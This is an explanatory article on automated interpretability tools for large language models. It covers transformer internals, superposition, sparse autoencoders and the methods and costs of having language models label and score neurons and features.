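# Automated interpretability tools for large language models: what they explain and what they cost

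## What lies inside a language model and what it means to explain it

Automated interpretability is the use of algorithms and AI models to find, describe and test the parts of a neural network that produce its behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations lead to its outputs. Much of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

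Developers train a language model instead of programming it line by line. They choose an architecture, a body of text and a training objective, and the training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who has the model can look up every one of these numbers, but their meaning is not obvious. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

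Developers can also test a model without examining its internals, by scoring its outputs on a set of inputs. This behavioural evaluation is fast and takes few resources. But two different mechanisms can give the same answers on every test question and different answers on a new one, and a test can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues give both limitations as reasons to examine the internals, though they acknowledge that this takes more computing and more of the researchers' time, and slows experiments.

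### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that suits people who want to analyze its parts, and later surveys use the same description.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Since layers only add, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the contributions of all earlier layers. A layer's contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

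Each layer has two halves. One is attention, which consists of several "heads" working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, extracts information from their streams, and adds a weighted mixture of it to the token's own stream. In the example, some head has to carry information about France to the stream of the last token, "is", because the model makes its prediction from that stream alone. A model without attention could use only the current token. At best, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it could learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

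The other half of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's stream separately. It contains the neurons, typically four for every entry in the residual stream. After the last layer, a table called the unembedding converts the stream for "is" into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" should have the highest probability.

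An activation is any number or list of numbers that the model computes along this path while processing a text. Activations change with every token, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

### A neuron fires

A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, and its output for each token is a single number. To compute it, the model multiplies each entry of the residual stream by one of the neuron's input weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, which in the original transformer turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector, and the model adds that vector, multiplied by the activation, to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly write the output of a whole MLP layer as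 a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …, where nᵢ = g(x · vᵢ)

Here x is the stream, vᵢ the input weights of neuron i, g the simple function, nᵢ the activation and wᵢ the output vector.

For example, suppose the stream has only four entries and is (1, 0.5, −1, 2) at the token "is". A neuron with input weights (2, 0, −1, 0.5) computes 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, so its activation is 4. If its output vector is (0, 0.5, 0, −0.25), it adds four times that, (0, 2, 0, −1), and the stream becomes (1, 2.5, −1, 1). If this is the last layer and the score for "Paris" is just the second entry of the stream, the neuron has raised that score from 0.5 to 2.5. At another token, where the stream is (−1, 0.5, 1, 2), the same neuron computes −2 + 0 − 1 + 1 = −2, so its activation is 0 and it adds nothing.

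Two standard experiments use these quantities. In an ablation, a researcher switches off part of the model, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as its average, and sees what changes. Setting the neuron's activation to 0 at "is" drops the score for "Paris" back to 0.5, so the neuron had added 2 points. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test what it causes. Replacing the 0 at the second token with the 4 from the first changes the stream there to (−1, 2.5, 1, 1) and raises the score for "Paris" by 2 points.

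In real models, thousands of neurons write to the stream at once, and later layers respond to changes in earlier ones. Sometimes they compensate for a missing part, which researchers call the hydra effect, so an ablation can understate what that part normally contributes. Many recent models also have gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream.

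### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Explaining a model would be much easier if every neuron fired for only one concept. Early work on image networks found some neurons that seemed to and others that plainly did not. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes the most famous of the second kind, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic.

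The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose that two neurons represent three concepts. Concept A sets them to (1, 0), concept B to (0, 1) and concept C to (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron fires for both A and C, but the two neurons together distinguish all three concepts as long as only one is present at a time. If A and B appear together, the neurons are at (1, 1), which looks like a strong C. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once. It also works far better in a space of thousands of dimensions, which has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

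If this hypothesis is right, a researcher who describes neurons one by one is describing the wrong units and must first recover the overlapping directions. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis cannot do this, because they never find more directions than the activation has dimensions (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Researchers therefore began to train second models, such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. With A, B and C in its dictionary, an SAE should rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from C alone rather than from equal parts of A and B, because its training favours using few features. For the same reason, it would rebuild (1, 1) from C even when the text contained A and B. Sparsity is an assumption about the model under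 study, and it can be wrong. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but imitates what an MLP layer computes, also using sparse features.

In this research, a feature is a direction in activation space, learned by a second model, that is meant to represent one concept. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour associated with it. Not every learned direction meets that standard, and they warn in their survey that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory.

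Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it is now in dispute. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it because, as the same survey reports, they can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for all its concepts. Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence in image models, now argues that the field misread that evidence. The answer affects research costs as well as theory, because a researcher who can work with the neurons directly does not need to train a second model.

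### What an activation contains, what a part does, how parts combine

People who say they have explained something inside a model may have answered any of three different questions, and evidence for one answer does not support the others.

Researchers may want to know what information can be read out of an activation, for instance whether the stream at "is" already carries the fact that the text is about a country. They often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but researchers need an intervention such as ablation or patching to determine whether the model uses it.

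Explaining what a neuron or feature does means explaining both what makes it fire and what its firing changes, and the two can look very different. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They found that it adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output. An existing automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

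A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues worked out an early example in a two-layer model without MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C using two attention heads, neither of which could do this alone. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's stream, so the stream of C contains information about B. At the final B, a head in the second layer gives a high weight to the token whose stream contains that information, and copies that token into the prediction.

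A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a run on an altered prompt. Few small circuits pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. They distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers test on a set of prompts, from circuits for the model's decision on a single prompt. Most current methods trace how a model produces a single token, so a behaviour that unfolds over several paragraphs is still hard to capture.

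### What automation can cover

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing its components and validating the descriptions. Software can perform any of these steps, and tools called "automated" differ a good deal in which ones they cover.

Some tools find the parts of a model. A program may ablate connections one at a time and keep those that matter, or an SAE may learn a dictionary of features. Other tools describe parts that are already available. A language model reads the passages on which a neuron or feature fires most strongly and writes a label, a short description of what it responds to or does. To test the label, another language model uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature will fire on new text, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. Accurate predictions are evidence that the label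 describes what makes the feature fire, but they don't test what the feature causes.

Researchers test an explanation to check its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model actually computes. An unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

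Automation also changes the pattern of mistakes, because a labelling model can repeat the same error across every feature it handles, whereas a researcher who misreads one neuron spoils only one label. Barez and colleagues recommend that experts check a random sample of the output, such as 5 per cent, without knowing which items the automated checks have flagged. In their scheme, people also set the scope, investigate odd cases and draw the conclusions, even in a heavily automated study.

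### Model sizes and kinds of cost

When Elhage and colleagues published their study of two-layer models in 2021, GPT-3 already had 96 layers. By 2022 researchers were tracing circuits by hand in GPT-2 small, a complete language model with only about a hundred million parameters. The models in Cammarata's recent audits include Qwen3-32B, which has about 300 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and Kimi K3, which has trillions, at least ten thousand times as many.

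Larger models also use more neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the count rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, far more than anyone could read through to explain one token.

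Automating that reading costs money because it requires running the model over a large body of text to record its activations, and training a second model takes further computing. This computing is commonly measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for one hour. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a sparse dictionary typically has more parameters than the model layer it is trained on, and that covering the whole model requires training one for every layer.

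When a commercial language model writes or tests the labels, its provider charges for each call, so the bill grows with the number of neurons or features. Storing activations also costs money. A residual stream of 5,000 entries at two bytes each takes up 10 kilobytes per token, so one layer's activations over a billion tokens fill 10 terabytes.

Automated interpretability also takes the time of researchers, who choose what to study, repair the pipeline and check the results. These researchers are scarce. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 company essay from Goodfire, gives a best guess that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time.

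## Having language models label neurons and features

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had an expert label 100 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by hand, which took six hours. At that pace, one person would need about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work, to label all 458,752 neurons of the model, which is small by current standards. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI published a procedure for having another language model label the neurons instead, and most later tools build on it.

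### Label, simulate, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons, as the subject model. They used GPT-4 as both the explainer, which writes labels for the subject's neurons, and the simulator, which tests those labels.

A program first runs excerpts from the subject model's training data through the model and records every neuron's activation at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the settings as 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, the explainer model receives the five excerpts with the highest activations, with one token and its activation per line, and writes a short label, such as "days of the week".

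The simulator receives this label and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Since a language model outputs a probability for each possible answer, the program averages the answers, weighted by probability. If the simulator gives 8 a probability of 70 per cent and 6 a probability of 30 per cent, the predicted activation is 7.4.

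The score is the correlation between the actual and the predicted activations:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the actual activation at token i, sᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they are unrelated to them.

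Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the test text is "Shops close Friday and Saturday", with one token per word. The neuron's activations are (0, 0, 6, 0, 4) and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 5, 0, 5). Both lists average 2. The products of the deviations from that average add up to 30. The squared deviations add up to 32 for the neuron and 30 for the simulator, so the score is 30/√(32 × 30) = 0.97.

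In a second text, "We met last Monday afternoon", the simulator predicts 5 at "Monday", but the neuron does not fire at all. The score over all ten tokens falls to 35/√(42 × 52.5) = 0.75. This neuron may respond only to the end of the week, in which case the label is too broad. The score reveals this problem only if the test texts mention a day earlier in the week.

The choice of test texts matters because most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts might contain no activation to predict. Bills and colleagues mixed five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with five random ones, according to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

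Bills and colleagues also proposed a test that intervenes on the subject. A program replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the subject's output probabilities move. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the simulated ones:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

If the average shifts the output by 0.10 and the simulated activations shift it by 0.04, the score is 0.6. This method comes closer to testing faithfulness, but it takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the OpenAI team found the correlation a reasonable substitute and mostly used that.

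### Results on GPT-2 XL

The team labelled all 307,200 neurons, but the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151. Huang and colleagues counted only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, with a label that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI remarked that most of these were not very interesting. Scores dropped in later layers and in larger subject models, which was a bad sign for a method meant to scale. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those people wrote.

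A low score can mean that the explainer did a bad job or that the neuron has no simple description. Bills and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. In layer 10, they searched for directions that were easier to label than single neurons by alternately labelling a direction and adjusting it to raise its score. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain is expected, because the search optimized the same score that the team reported. Still, the result suggested that learned features are better to label than neurons.

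The format of the explainer's prompt also mattered, at least for weaker models. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list with ordinary text followed by the most strongly activating tokens. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959, making explanations cheaper. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, which is still low. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference to the score.

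### Yes-or-no questions instead of simulated activations

Sparse autoencoders (covered in the next section) soon produced millions of features, and simulating each one's activations token by token became too expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a pipeline with simpler tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version in more detail.

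They argue that an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so a label mainly needs to predict whether the feature fires at all. In their detection test, a language model reads the label and five passages and picks the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test. On features from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51 on both.

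The fuzzing and detection tests can disagree, which is useful. One feature's label described verbs that connect a subject with further details, typically in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognize a marked "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb.

EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving comes from scoring. EleutherAI lists the cost of scoring a million features with Claude as $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing.

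These low prices cover very little testing, because the price list allows for only one call with five passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a million labels from Llama 3.1 70B at $200. Testing the labels more thoroughly, by using detection on 100 passages for each, adds $5,880, about 29 times the cost of the labels.

The cheaper tests seem to measure label quality about as well as simulation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. An even cheaper method, which uses a small embedding model to compare the label with each passage, costs $50 for 100,000 features, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.32. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger and more expensive explainer, did not score much higher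 than those from Llama.

### A fine-tuned explainer for every neuron in Llama

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce kept simulation but reduced the computation it needs by training a small model to do it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a label and a text and directly output an activation level for each token. The simulator needs no long prompt or worked examples, so the team could score many candidate labels for every neuron and keep the best.

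They built the explainer similarly. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, wrote 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, and the team used the simulator to select the highest-scoring label for each neuron. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to produce the selected labels directly. With 50 attempts per neuron, the fine-tuned explainer matched the quality that the original model would have needed about 150 attempts to reach.

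Llama's neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron needed two labels. The fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 candidate labels for each sign of all 458,752 neurons. Writing them cost $15,951 in API charges, and the simulation took 2,891 GPU-hours, which cost $5,174. The total is $0.046 per neuron, or less than a tenth of a cent per candidate. This excludes the cost of running the subject model over the source texts, a million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text.

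On 100 random neurons, the automated labels averaged 0.61 on fresh text and the expert's labels 0.55. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but wrote only about three labels per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. The simulator had also been trained on labels much like the automated ones. To check whether this biased the scores, the team had an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B score both sets as well, and the automated labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. Because scores depend this much on the simulator, these numbers can't be compared directly with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL.

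Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator could learn to associate wordings with activations in ways that mean nothing to a human reader. An uninformative label might then score well.

### An agent that tests and revises its labels

In all these pipelines, the explainer gets no feedback on whether its label was right. OpenAI had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 for counterexamples and having it revise its labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) turns this into a loop run by an AI agent, a language model that can call tools and act on the results.

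The agent starts from an ordinary label. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the subject model and records the activations. It then rates the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. It uses the weakest results to guide the next revision. A low detection score, for example, suggests that the label is too broad. After up to four rounds, the agent ranks all the labels by their average position on the seven measures. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

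With GPT-4o mini, this took 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and about three minutes per feature, and cost $0.0061. A one-shot label took one call, 727 tokens and seven seconds, and cost $0.0002. The reported difference in cost is 34-fold.

| Method | What the price covers | Price per neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, as estimated by EleutherAI | Label and simulation score | $0.13 |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 | Label and a short test | $0.0009 |
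| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Label and a short test | $0.0057 |
| Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Label only | $0.0002 |
| Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Label and detection on 100 passages | $0.0061 |
| Choi and colleagues | 50 candidate labels with simulation scores | $0.046 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, GPT-4o mini | One-shot label, no test | $0.0002 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, GPT-4o mini | Up to four rounds of testing and revision | $0.0061 |

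Labeling with a stronger model costs more. The paper's projected cost for GPT-5.4 is $0.124 per feature, or $124,000 for a million features. The actual cost could be nearer $0.40 per feature, because the paper's projection for GPT-4o mini, $0.002, is a third of the measured cost.

It is less clear how much the extra spending improved the labels. A revised label ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each ranking compared up to four revised labels with one original. With four revisions, all as good as the original, a random ranking would put a revised label first 80 per cent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure (the Claude run covered only 60 features), and GPT-4o mini's is below it, which suggests that its typical revision was no better than the original. The win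 rates also come from the same ranking that selects the winner, whereas Choi and colleagues scored their selected labels again on fresh text.

Individual cases are more encouraging. For one feature in Gemma 2, the original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent's tests indicated that the feature responds to informal French, which the original label didn't mention. The measurements were noisy even in this case. Two of the revised labels described colloquial French in almost the same way, but the prompts written for one activated the feature strongly, while those written for the other activated it slightly less than their controls did. The sample was small, with only twelve prompts of each kind.

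For that cost, researchers get a record they can check of every label the agent tried and every test it ran. The system can also search for relevant features before it labels them. On a small model trained on Python code, it found two of four neurons that researchers had identified by hand. By the authors' estimate, the manual analysis took about a day, and the automated search took less than two minutes.

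### Weak activations and effects on the output

Most of these explainers receive only the passages that activate a neuron or feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole range of activations. For one Gemma feature, the explainer used the strongest examples to produce a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When weaker examples were included, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and its detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A wider sample can also make the label worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a clear label that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

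Weak activations are also common enough to matter for behaviour. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs than the highest ones do. A label that is accurate for the strongest examples can therefore describe little of the neuron's overall effect.

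Another problem is that some features rarely fire. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features in its larger dictionaries never fired, and about another 15 per cent fired at most 200 times. A longer or better-matched body of text helps but takes more computing.

A label can describe what makes a neuron fire without explaining what its firing changes. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the label would be the same. Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects directly with activation patching. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a neuron labelled as responding to years with its activation from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the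 answer should have changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels suggested. The labels may still be right about what triggers the neurons, and one neuron among thousands may be too weak to change an answer alone. But edits to the model based on these labels would probably not have worked as intended.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. They devised a test called intervention scoring for such cases. The subject model writes one text normally and another while a program manipulates the feature. A second model then measures how much more likely the label seems given the manipulated text than given the normal one. Features with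 low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low score on the usual tests may mean that the explainer described what activates the feature when it should have described the feature's effects.

### Labels that are too broad

Broad labels can score well, as the weekday example showed. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely this is for a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of five random excerpts will contain it. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the label can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

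They then audited 300 of the 307,200 GPT-2 XL labels, drawn from the highest-scoring group (at least 0.8). For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64 per cent of these (the precision). The researchers also collected strings on which the neurons did fire, and only 50 per cent of those fitted the label (the recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, labels with higher original scores were not more accurate.

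Detection and fuzzing are only a partial remedy. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Random passages that don't activate the feature seldom contain "stop", so the overly broad label "the word stop" passes easily. When EleutherAI had a model write new passages to fit each label, a significant fraction of the labels produced passages that did not activate the feature. The agent's matched controls address this weakness if the agent includes the right ones.

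### Tests of label quality since 2025

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 measures of label quality with two sanity checks, which examine whether a measure's score changes when a label covers too little or too much. Only five passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), AUPRC and IoU. Since correlation passed, the problem with the original score seems to be the choice of test texts, and a team could fix it by sampling more widely.

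Human raters can check labels independently, but they used to be too expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of neurons in image models, cut the cost of a crowdsourced evaluation from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative inputs and accounting statistically for raters' mistakes. In the 2026 supplement by Oikarinen, the budget is about $2.20 per neuron-label pair, with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, but the expected error in the correlation is still 20 to 25 per cent. That budget is roughly 360 times the price of the agent's whole loop with GPT-4o mini, so people can check a sample of labels but not a full dictionary.

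Unreliable labels also cause problems for research that builds on them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe features, using existing automated labels as the correct answers. The paper examined 100 descriptions that an automated judge had scored zero. It attributed 43.5 per cent of these failures to poor original labels, 11 per cent to the judge, and only about 27 per cent to clear mistakes by the fine-tuned model. In some cases the model's description was better than the original label.

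*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) identified features in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 that distinguish good summaries from bad ones while the models act as judges. To interpret these features, the researchers looked up 140 of them on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. The labels mostly described numbers and code and had little to do with summary quality. This is partly because the researchers recorded activations just before the model gives its score, where features for producing numbers should be active. The labels may well be right about what usually triggers these features, but they did not help explain how the models judge a summary.

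## Sparse dictionaries trained on production models

OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL scored far better on learned directions than on single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands or millions of such directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. Anthropic tried the method in 2023 on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and Goodfire has since applied it to a model with a trillion parameters.

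### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

An SAE has two layers. Researchers train it on activations from one place in the subject model, most often the residual stream after a chosen layer. The first layer, the encoder, computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, eᵢ the encoder weights of feature i, bᵢ a learned constant, and ReLU the function that turns negative totals into zero. Together, the numbers fᵢ form the sparse code. It has many more entries than x, but nearly all of them are zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

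x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts all these weights to lower a loss with two terms. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which the researchers weight by choosing λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without making the code any sparser.

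As an example, take activations with three entries and a dictionary of four features:

- "France", with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- "capital cities", with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- "cooking", with direction (−1, 0, 0)
- "poetry", with direction (0, −1, 0)

Suppose that the encoder weights equal these directions, that all the constants are zero, and that the activation at some token is (10, 5, 1). The encoder computes 6 + 4 = 10 for "France" and 8 − 3 = 5 for "capital cities". The totals for "cooking" and "poetry" are −10 and −5, which become zero. The code is therefore (10, 5, 0, 0), and the decoder adds up two features:

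10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (10, 5, 0)

The SAE reconstructs the first two entries but not the third, because no feature in the dictionary points in that direction. The reconstruction error is 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 1.5, so the loss is 2.5.

The penalty also distorts the code by shrinking its values. If "France" drops from 10 to 9.95, the error rises by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005, so training reduces the value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* with a variant called TopK. Their encoder keeps only the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no penalty and is just the reconstruction error. In the example, k = 2 gives the same code as before, with a loss of 1. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only "France", the reconstruction is (6, 8, 0), and the loss is 26.

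TopK gives every token exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text is, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. Google DeepMind uses a third version, JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to a trillion parameters

Templeton and colleagues worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the network, partly because the stream is smaller than an MLP layer and so requires less compute, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was at least 0.65, where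 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Anthropic withheld the size of the model and left the units off some plots, so outsiders cannot work out what the project cost.

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a TopK dictionary with 16 million features (which they call latents) for GPT-4. They trained it on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens. It was so large that they split it into 512 parts to run across many processors.

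Both teams studied how the computing needed to train an SAE grows with its size. It is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens, and a larger dictionary also needs more tokens. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for training to level off grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times as large would need about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the computing. OpenAI did not have enough computing to train its largest SAE to the point where training leveled off.

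These projects each covered a single layer, whereas Google DeepMind set out to cover every layer of its open Gemma models. For the first release, Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15 per cent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. The second release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs at three places in every layer, with 16,000 or 256,000 features each, and dictionaries of up to a million features at four selected layers. They also trained transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits, as later sections describe, and adapted the whole set to the chat versions of the models. In its announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and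 training more than a trillion parameters in total. Neither document gives the computing time.

The Qwen Team at Alibaba published a similar set for its own models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers every layer of seven models with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters. For the 27-billion-parameter model, each layer's dictionary has 81,920 features, and each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, each with 5,120 entries. That makes 839 million parameters per layer and 54 billion across all 64 layers, twice as many as the model has. Alibaba Cloud says the training data was 0.5 billion tokens, an eightieth of what OpenAI used. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separately added SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of three smaller Qwen3 models.

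Goodfire has trained SAEs on the largest model. After releasing SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, it trained and released two for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). One covers general reasoning and the other mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model that large, so Goodfire also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

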